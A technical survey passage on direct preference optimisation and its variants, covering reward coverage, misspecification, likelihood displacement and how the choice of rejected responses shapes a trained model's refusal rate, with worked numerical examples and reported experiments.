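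Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the KL divergence from the reference model was 44.9 nats after DPO and 27.1 after HyPO, and the win rates were 42.2% and 46.4%. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the DPO policy diverged from the reference by at least 0.85 nats per token after one pass over the data. HyPO's win rates were still below those of reinforcement learning, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and reinforcement learning.

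### Links through shared parameters

A language model uses the same parameters to produce the probabilities of all responses, so training on responses A and B also changes the probability of C. This can determine how the model ranks responses that the data doesn't compare. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, in which the policy scored each response by a weighted sum of its features. The data compared only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. DPO still raised the best response's probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. In a test with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data even though nothing indicated that they were good.

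Shared parameters determine an estimate, but it may be wrong. Suppose a single parameter w controls all three scores in the A/B/C example. Raising w by 1 adds 1 to the score of A, subtracts 1 from the score of B and adds k to the score of C. Fitting the odds of 4 to 1 requires w = log 2, which multiplies C's weight by 2^k before normalisation. With the same data, the policy refuses 99% of the time if k = −3 and 58% of the time if k = 3. A positive k could arise if raters prefer A for its friendly tone and C, the harmful answer, is friendly too.

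### When the model cannot fit the target

Shared parameters can also make it impossible to fit all the comparisons at once. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. With unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry rater, the DPO loss equals, apart from a constant,

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( P*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_π(y preferred to y′) )

Here n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between responses y and y′, P* is the rater's preference probability, and P_π is the probability implied by the implicit rewards. Minimising this sum projects the rater's preferences onto the closest set that the model can express, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. If the model can match every preference, every term is zero at the minimum and the weights don't matter.

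Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 2. The first response's implicit reward is βθ higher than the third's and 2βθ higher than the second's.

When comparisons between the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO sets βθ = 1 because the true reward gap between them is 1. This fits the dominant comparison exactly but raises the first response above the second, which reverses the rater's preference. The table gives the results for β = 1.

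| Training | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs first against third | 1.0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, almost all pairs first against second | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.4 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.0 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 |

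Even with error-free labels and unlimited data, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the first–third pair is about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two pairs, assuming those two are equally common. RLHF with accurate rewards can't lower the average reward, because keeping the reference model is always an option and incurs no KL penalty.

The reference model in this example covers every response well, with C_glo = 3. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, but their proof assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate on the reference model's responses. No value of θ makes them accurate here, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient. DPO needs both coverage and a model that can fit the rewards.

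### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number δ, which training adds to its implicit reward. These offsets absorb the parts of the reward that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could also absorb the preferences themselves, so that the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

E[ δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ] = 0

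where the expectation runs over the reference model's responses and the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters. Offsets that satisfy this condition are changes in reward that would not alter the first step of RLHF from the reference model.

In the three-response example, the condition forces the first and second responses to have equal offsets. The gap between them must therefore come from θ, which gives 2βθ = −1. Setting their shared offset 1.5 higher than the third response's accounts for the remaining gaps. All the preferences then fit exactly, so the result no longer depends on how common each pair is, as long as every pair appears. With β = 5, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.10 and RLHF gives −0.11. With β = 1, they differ more, at −0.5 and −1.0, because the theory describes only small departures from the reference model.

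Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. In some subjects, including biology, history and law, DPO lowered accuracy while AuxDPO raised it. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear in further tests where they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited flexibility causes the problem.

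The theory supports the large-model version only loosely. When a model has far more parameters than training responses, its gradients will usually be linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

Even a direct comparison may not determine a finite ratio, because unanimous labels make the observed odds infinite. The optimal policy then never gives the losing response, for any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that labels are often unanimous by chance. If raters prefer a response 80% of the time, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single rater's label is always unanimous.

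When the labels always favour one response in a pair, fitting them exactly requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF overfits less than DPO in this case because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the gap. In the paper's test with three responses and one label for each pair, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every strength of regularisation tested.

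Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the data, minus τ times the KL divergence. The resulting loss for a pair is

( log [π(y+ | x)/π_ref(y+ | x)] − log [π(y− | x)/π_ref(y− | x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The squared loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2τ) and rises if the gap grows further. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous labels, the optimal policy produces the preferred response 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Asadi and colleagues attribute the finite gap to softened labels rather than to the squared loss. The logistic loss also has a finite optimal gap if training treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, a variant called conservative DPO. With ε = 0.1, the target gap in implicit reward is log 9, or about 2.2.

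IPO does not compensate for missing comparisons. In the A/B/C example with τ = 1, it makes A about 1.35 times as likely as B but leaves the probability of C undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio within a pair but not how far each response moves from its reference probability. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage too.

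### What stronger regularisation adds

χPO, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, introduce, changes one function in the DPO loss. Write z for the density ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO uses β log z as the implicit reward, and χPO uses β(z + log z). The extra term comes from adding the χ² divergence, half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference model's responses, to the KL penalty. Raising a response to 100 times its reference probability increases its implicit reward by 4.6β under DPO and by 103.6β under χPO, so χPO requires much stronger evidence for a large departure.

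If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β), while χPO's limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Because its limit is lower, χPO needs enough data only for the policy it is supposed to match, a weaker requirement called single-policy coverage, while DPO's known guarantees need enough for the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The χPO guarantee also assumes that the model can represent χPO's ideal policy and that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by no more than a fixed amount.

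χPO relies heavily on that last assumption when comparisons are missing. In the A/B/C example, χPO's loss alone allows any refusal rate, because no term involves C. If the gap in implicit reward between any two responses is capped at 4, with β = 1, DPO could still give the harmful answer up to 71% of the time, while χPO could give it at most 28%.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR summaries. The table gives win rates for two values of β after one and four passes over the data.

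| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears where DPO can move far from the reference model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, another method with single-policy coverage. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, favouring responses on which they agree. The proof covers policies that can set every response's probability separately. Large models that start from the same parameters might agree about C without any evidence.

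### The starting model and early stopping

The reference model restrains DPO less than its place in the loss suggests. In the A/B/C example, the loss depends on π_ref only through the ratio of A to B. A reference model with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, which almost always gives the harmful answer, would therefore produce exactly the same loss for every policy as the example's original reference model. In practice, the two cases differ because developers usually start training from the reference model. A policy that starts with a 90% refusal rate and changes only a little will still refuse most of the time, because of its starting point rather than the loss.

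Early stopping limits how far the policy moves and keeps the gaps finite when labels are unanimous, though Asadi and colleagues note that the pair's total probability remains undetermined. The stopping point can matter a lot. In Huang and colleagues' results, DPO's win rate at β = 0.05 fell from 55.8% after one pass to 38.0% after four, and at β = 0.005 even one pass was too many. Early stopping also doesn't control which way the policy moves. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it.

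Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that IPO's target for a pair is the reference model's log-ratio plus the fixed margin 1/(2τ). If the reference model gives a harmful answer 100 times the probability of the chosen refusal, IPO with τ = 0.5 reaches zero loss on that pair while the harmful answer is still 37 times as likely as the refusal. Making the refusal more likely would require τ below about 0.11. IPO sets no such target for responses outside the pairs, and their probabilities depend on the starting model and the path gradient descent takes from it.

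## Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls more. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They say it occurs on a dataset if training reduces the preference loss and also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and for a single pair if the log-probability of that pair's chosen response falls.

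Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for example because they give the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses with the opposite meaning. The effect extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses on held-out test data.

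### A fall needs shared parameters

Consider a model that stores a separate score, or logit, for every response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is then just the difference between their logits. A gradient step on one pair raises the chosen logit by some amount ε, lowers the rejected one by ε and leaves all the others alone. No other response gains on the chosen one, so its probability must rise. For small ε,

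Δ log π(y+ | x) = ε [1 − π(y+ | x) + π(y− | x)]

which is always positive. The chosen response can therefore fall only if the same parameters affect several responses, as they do in every language model.

A language model turns the prompt and the response so far into a vector called the hidden state, h. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector called its output embedding, W, and the token's logit is the inner product of W and h. A change in h can therefore change the logits of all tokens at once.

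A one-dimensional example shows how this can lower the probability of the chosen response. Suppose h and the embeddings are single numbers, "No" is the chosen response and "Never" is the rejected one. The embeddings are 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes", and fixed offsets in the logits give starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The logit of "No" minus that of "Never" changes by (2 − 3) times any change in h, so training widens the gap by lowering h. Each token's log-probability then changes in proportion to its embedding minus the average embedding, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

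| Token | Embedding | Change in log-probability per unit fall in h | Starting probability | Probability after h falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2 | −0.6 | 60% | 27% |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | −1.6 | 20% | 6% |
| Yes | −2 | +3.4 | 20% | 67% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 3:1 to about 5:1, so the loss improves, but the model now mostly answers "Yes". "Never" lies in the same direction as "No" but further along, so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it away from "No".

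Training normally updates the embeddings too. At the same learning rate, this adds 0.6h² to the change for "No", making the total −0.6 + 0.6h². "No" then loses probability only while h is between −1 and 1. If training changed only the embeddings, "No" would never lose probability.

### Embedding geometry and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues generalise this example to vectors of any size. Their theorems treat the hidden states as directly trainable and describe the effect of very small training steps. For a single pair with one-token responses, two kinds of similarity push the chosen token's probability down. The first is between the output embeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and the second is between the embeddings of other likely tokens and the difference vector, W(chosen) − W(rejected).

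The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose embeddings point most strongly along the difference vector. In the example, this vector equals −1, and only "Yes" lies on that side. In a real model, subtracting the embedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of what the two words have in common, so the result may point in a direction that has little to do with "No". Razin and colleagues often found that the difference had a large component unrelated to the preferred token. Because embeddings encode meaning partly through their directions, a token with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

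For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter as well. Their contribution is a sum of inner products, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive in the models and datasets tested, so Razin and colleagues replaced them all with one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

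CHES = H+ · H− − H+ · H+

Here H+ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H− is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. For example, if H+ is (3, 0), a rejected response with H− = (4, 1) scores 12 − 9 = 3, and one with H− = (1, 3) scores 3 − 9 = −6. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

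The score also depends on length. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response usually has a higher score. A normalised version divides by the lengths to reduce this bias.

Training on other examples can further lower the chosen token's probability. Suppose the model is also trained to prefer "Yes" to "Sure" on a second, similar prompt, and that on the first prompt "Yes" is fairly likely and "Sure" is not. Raising the logit of "Yes" then takes probability from "No", the chosen token on the first prompt. Because the prompts share output embeddings, a chosen token can lose probability when there are several prompts, even if the hidden states are frozen.

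### Experiments with single tokens

Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multi-token responses or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a setting without most of these complications. They used the Persona dataset, in which the model indicates with one token whether it agrees with the statement in the prompt. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token at the start of training and at its lowest point during training.

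| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
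| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ from the chosen token only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the large falls for "Yes over No" were harmless. The harmful cases involved two tokens with similar meanings. Results were similar for base models without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO. Displacement therefore requires neither SFT nor a large dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to fit one pair. However, SFT had left most of the chosen tokens with probabilities close to one, so they had almost no room to rise and falls were easy to find.

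### Experiments with ordinary preference data

To test CHES on full-length responses, Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another dataset of general instructions. They took subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score and trained a separate model on each subset with DPO. They then measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. They averaged the UltraFeedback results over three runs.

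Ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The likelihood of chosen responses fell sharply after training on the highest-scoring pairs and rose after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The pattern held for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and also on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

They repeated the experiment with subsets sorted by two simpler measures. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement, and the average log-probability rose in almost all of these subsets. This is good evidence that CHES identifies the pairs responsible. The reason is less clear, because high-scoring pairs often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one, so the subsets differed in length as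 well as in similarity.

### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement without reference to embeddings. Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g+ − g−, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

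chosen: ‖g+‖² − g+ · g−

rejected: g+ · g− − ‖g−‖²

The gap grows by ‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative, but the individual changes can have either sign. The chosen response becomes less likely if the inner product g+ · g− exceeds ‖g+‖², and the rejected response becomes more likely if it exceeds ‖g−‖². In the example with "No" and "Never", the gradients with respect to h are 0.6 and 1.6, and the formulas give changes of −0.6 and −1.6, as before. Preferring "Never" to "No" would instead make both more likely. This also matters for safety, since training could make a rejected harmful answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which makes both responses less likely.

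These formulas are consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorems, which express the inner products in terms of embeddings and hidden states. The CHES score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall, g+ · g− − ‖g+‖², but with sums of hidden states in place of gradients.

Yuan and colleagues prove that when responses are single tokens, the chosen token's probability always rises, but their proof assumes frozen hidden states and equal probabilities for all plausible tokens. Razin and colleagues trained whole networks and saw the probability fall in every run. Freezing h is also enough to prevent the fall in the one-dimensional example.

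### Small edits

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPOP in 2024, observed that the probability of chosen responses fell when the chosen and rejected responses differed by only a few tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the tokens after the difference. Suppose the responses are identical except for one word in the middle, and a later token has probability 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one. The gradient pushes the token's logit up with strength 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the chosen response and down with strength 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the rejected one. If the two contexts share all their parameters, the net push is downwards.

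With only one alternative token, the log-probability of each repeated token in the chosen response falls by 0.04 times the step size. The log-probability of the differing word rises by 1 times the step size if the two words start out equally likely. About 25 repeated tokens would therefore cancel the gain, and a longer ending would make the whole chosen response less likely.

To test this prediction, Yuan and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, with the wrong label as the rejected response. The chosen response gained probability when the label was a single word. It lost probability when both responses had the same short ending after the label, and lost more when that ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some tokens in the shared ending were almost parallel.

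Edit distance is a good guide to shared gradients when one response is a near copy of the other, so its failure on UltraFeedback does not contradict this result. Most responses in a general dataset are not near copies, and two refusals with no words in common can still have similar hidden states.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines what happens when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely. Lowering log π(y−) in a softmax raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and a small step pushes down only the last. Per unit of step size, the log-probability of the first token rises by about 0.23, while those of the second and third fall by about 0.18 and 0.23, even though nothing in the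 data disfavors them. Ren and Sutherland call this transfer of probability to the most likely output the squeezing effect. If the step pushed down the first token instead, all the others would gain.

They looked for it in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of them and random sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the total log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training was concentrating probability on the most likely next tokens, which may help explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO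 training.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, which has single-token responses and frozen hidden states. The side effects of pushing the chosen token up exactly cancel those of pushing the rejected token down, so each step only raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. The chosen token's probability therefore always rises. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of model and treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon, so the objection applies there too.

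The objection is weaker for longer responses. After the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts also differ, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing becomes more complicated in this case. Their measurements are good evidence that probability concentrates on the most likely tokens, but they don't isolate the cause.

Their remedy doesn't settle the question either. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those from the usual procedure 47% of the time before DPO, 65% after two passes and 69% after four. Claude preferred them 47%, 52% and 60% of the time. Both the squeezing and entanglement accounts predict this improvement. On the entanglement account,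 it occurs because a likelier rejected response tends to have a smaller gradient, and so lowers the chosen response's probability less.

Both accounts also suggest that the worst rejected responses to train on are those the model would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images and text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO reduces the weight of pairs with easy negatives, but often not enough to suppress their gradients.

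### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add −λ log π(y+ | x) to the loss. This term is the SFT loss on the chosen responses, weighted by λ. Several losses include it, such as CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with TL;DR summaries, chosen responses gained probability under all three but lost it under DPO.

The extra SFT term changes what the loss estimates, because it pulls the policy towards p+ regardless of how strongly raters prefer the chosen responses. It also keeps raising the probability of the chosen response after the preference part of the loss has levelled off, so the probability of the rejected response may start to rise too.

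DPOP applies the extra push only when it is needed. Its loss is

−log σ( u(y+) − u(y−) − λ max(0, log [π_ref(y+ | x) / π(y+ | x)]) )

where u is the implicit reward. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, the weight on the chosen gradient rises from β to β + λ. DPOP therefore leaves the DPO loss unchanged for policies that have not displaced the chosen response. If the ideal policy gives some chosen response less than its reference probability, however, DPOP pulls away from that policy.

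NCA reaches a similar result by fixing the level of each implicit reward, not just the gap between them.

### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, investigate the KL penalty as a possible cause of displacement. They write a general penalty as the average of f(z) over the reference model's responses, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is the density ratio. Setting f(z) = z log z gives the KL divergence. For suitable f, DPO's derivation gives a loss with the implicit reward β f′(z).

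They then prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under this weaker penalty, the penalty for a response in the dataset is smallest when its ratio z is at the minimum of f. For z log z, the minimum is at 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the optimal policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, whether it was chosen or rejected. For χPO, the corresponding limit is about 57%. Pipano and colleagues therefore call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above.

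This argument concerns only one of the problems that lead to the DPO loss. The original problem, with its penalty on all responses, leads to the same loss and doesn't require such a fall. Pipano and colleagues also prove that their condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(z) = ½(log z)², whose minimum is at z = 1. The implicit reward becomes β (log z)/z, which falls steeply once a response drops below its reference probability. With β = 0.01, as in their main experiment, a rejected response whose log-probability has fallen by 5 nats has an implicit reward of −7.4, compared with −0.05 under DPO. If the chosen response's probability has not changed, the SquaredPO loss is almost zero, while DPO still pushes the two responses apart at nearly its initial strength. This early levelling-off probably explains much of the protection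 against likelihood displacement. The reward also peaks at z = e, so the loss discourages large increases in probability.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over TL;DR, updating only small matrices added to the model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
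| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's at any point. The probability of chosen responses still fell, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The settings were standard for DPO and not tuned for SquaredPO, so a better β might let it learn more.

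### Rebalancing the two gradients

A decomposition published in April 2026 brings most of these losses into one framework. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for any loss on a pair as

d+ g+ − d− g−

The model and the data determine the gradients, while the loss determines only the weights d+ and d−. DPO always sets the weights equal. Adding a likelihood term increases d+, and losses that score the two responses separately can change each weight independently.

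Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and suppose it is positive, as it usually is. The chosen response avoids falling and the rejected one avoids rising when

ρ ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ ≤ d+/d− ≤ (1/ρ) ‖g−‖/‖g+‖

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and ρ = 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses become less likely. A ratio above 2.5 would make both more likely. In the example with "No" and "Never", the gradients with respect to h are parallel, so the band shrinks to the single value 2.67. At that ratio neither token's probability changes, and no other ratio can raise one while lowering the other.

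Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that d+/d− equals ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. When applied exactly to each pair, this rescaling need not change what DPO estimates, because each response keeps the same scaling factor whether it is chosen or rejected. The updates from the two orders of a pair therefore still cancel at the original log-odds. The practical version estimates the ratios from the last layer and averages them over training steps, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

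On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, and DDRO's from 16.5% to 36.3%. These gains seem to come from fixing training runs that had failed. Without calibration, both models scored about chance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and DDRO solved none of the grade-school mathematics problems. SimPO, a loss that averages log-probabilities over length, scored 36.4% both with and without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO training had not failed, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8% to 45.3%.

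Calibration also didn't guarantee the intended behaviour at every step. Random variation between batches can move the ratio out of the band, and the ratio often entered the band only after an early phase of training.

Other remedies address specific parts of the problem. *ACPO* (2026), designed for vision-language models, constrains the two rewards asymmetrically so that training acts mostly on the rejected response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse, and adds a regularisation term aimed at them.

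### Displacement in reinforcement learning

GRPO also trains the model to make some responses more likely and others less likely, so a similar effect is possible. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds a mild form of it and calls it lazy likelihood displacement. The term covers correct responses whose log-probability falls during training or rises by less than a small threshold ε. Many reported cases may therefore be slow learning rather than a loss of probability.

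The causes resemble those in DPO. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, the harm comes mainly from incorrect responses that the model considers unlikely or that resemble correct ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares GRPO with a version that ignores incorrect responses. The model's confidence in correct answers rose considerably more with that version on most questions. The work still advises against discarding incorrect responses, since they may help exploration, and suggests reducing the influence of only their harmful tokens.

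Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO samples its responses from the current policy, so a bad response that gains probability will soon appear in the samples and receive a low reward. In the example, the model would start to answer "Yes" and training would then lower the probability of "Yes". DPO on a fixed dataset containing only "No" and "Never" cannot make this correction. GRPO's correction depends on the reward function scoring the bad response low, and it happens only after that response has become likely enough to be sampled.

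### When a fall is harmless or useful

The log-probability of a particular text is a poor measure of how well a model behaves. If the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response falls by 0.05 nats, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, although each token's probability has fallen by only about 5%. The model may be spreading probability over more wordings of the same answer. DPO has improved instruction following in many models despite displacement, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting.

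A preferred response should sometimes lose probability. Suppose three responses each start with probability 1/3 and have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them about 71%, 26% and 4%. The middle response wins every comparison with the worst one, but it should lose probability because a better response exists. A dataset might contain only the pair in which it wins. DPO sometimes changes the probability in the right direction in such cases, as it did in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment. But that result depended on helpful shared features, and the same mechanism moves the probability of "Yes" in the wrong direction.

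Whether to preserve the probability of the chosen responses also depends on their quality. There is good reason to preserve it if a strong model or a careful person wrote them, but there may be little reason if the policy generated both responses and a rater picked the less bad one. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore say that suppressing the rejected response while preserving the chosen one is not always optimal.

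Pushing down the probability of rejected responses may also have benefits that SFT lacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this downward push in DPO from the upward push on chosen responses. On prompts like those in training, the upward push accounted for most of the effect. On unfamiliar prompts, the downward push began to shape the model's behaviour later in training, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. A remedy that only weakens the downward push could lose this advantage.

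Displacement is more likely to be harmful in mathematics and reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO often lowers performance on such tasks, where only a few responses are correct. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement there is catastrophic, which is reasonable for short final answers but too strong for written solutions, since a model can phrase the same correct proof in many ways. Refusals can also be phrased in many ways, so one refusal can lose nearly all its probability without changing the refusal rate, provided that other refusals gain that probability.

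## How the choice of rejected responses changes refusals

Two developers can use the same prompts, chosen responses and reference model and still train models with opposite refusal behaviour, because DPO's ideal policy also depends on the rejected responses. For example, a model might refuse a harmful prompt, evade it with a vague, unhelpful reply, or comply. Suppose the reference model refuses 50% of the time, evades 30% and complies 20%, while the source of chosen responses is safer and refuses 80% of the time, evades 15% and complies 5%. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent and β = 1, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · p+/p−, where p+ and p− are a response's probabilities under the chosen and rejected sources. The table applies this formula to four rejected sources.

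| Rejected source (refuse, evade, comply) | Density ratios p+/p− | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 4, 0.5, 0.1 | 92.2%, 6.9%, 0.9% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% (same as π_ref) | 1.6, 0.5, 0.25 | 80%, 15%, 5% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.14, 0.75, 0.5 | 63.7%, 25.1%, 11.2% |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.89, 1.88, 2.5 | 29.5%, 37.3%, 33.2% |

The last source of rejected responses refuses more often than the source of chosen responses, so the objective penalizes refusals. Training lowers the model's refusal rate from 50% to about 30% and raises its compliance rate from 20% to 33%, although only 5% of the chosen responses comply.

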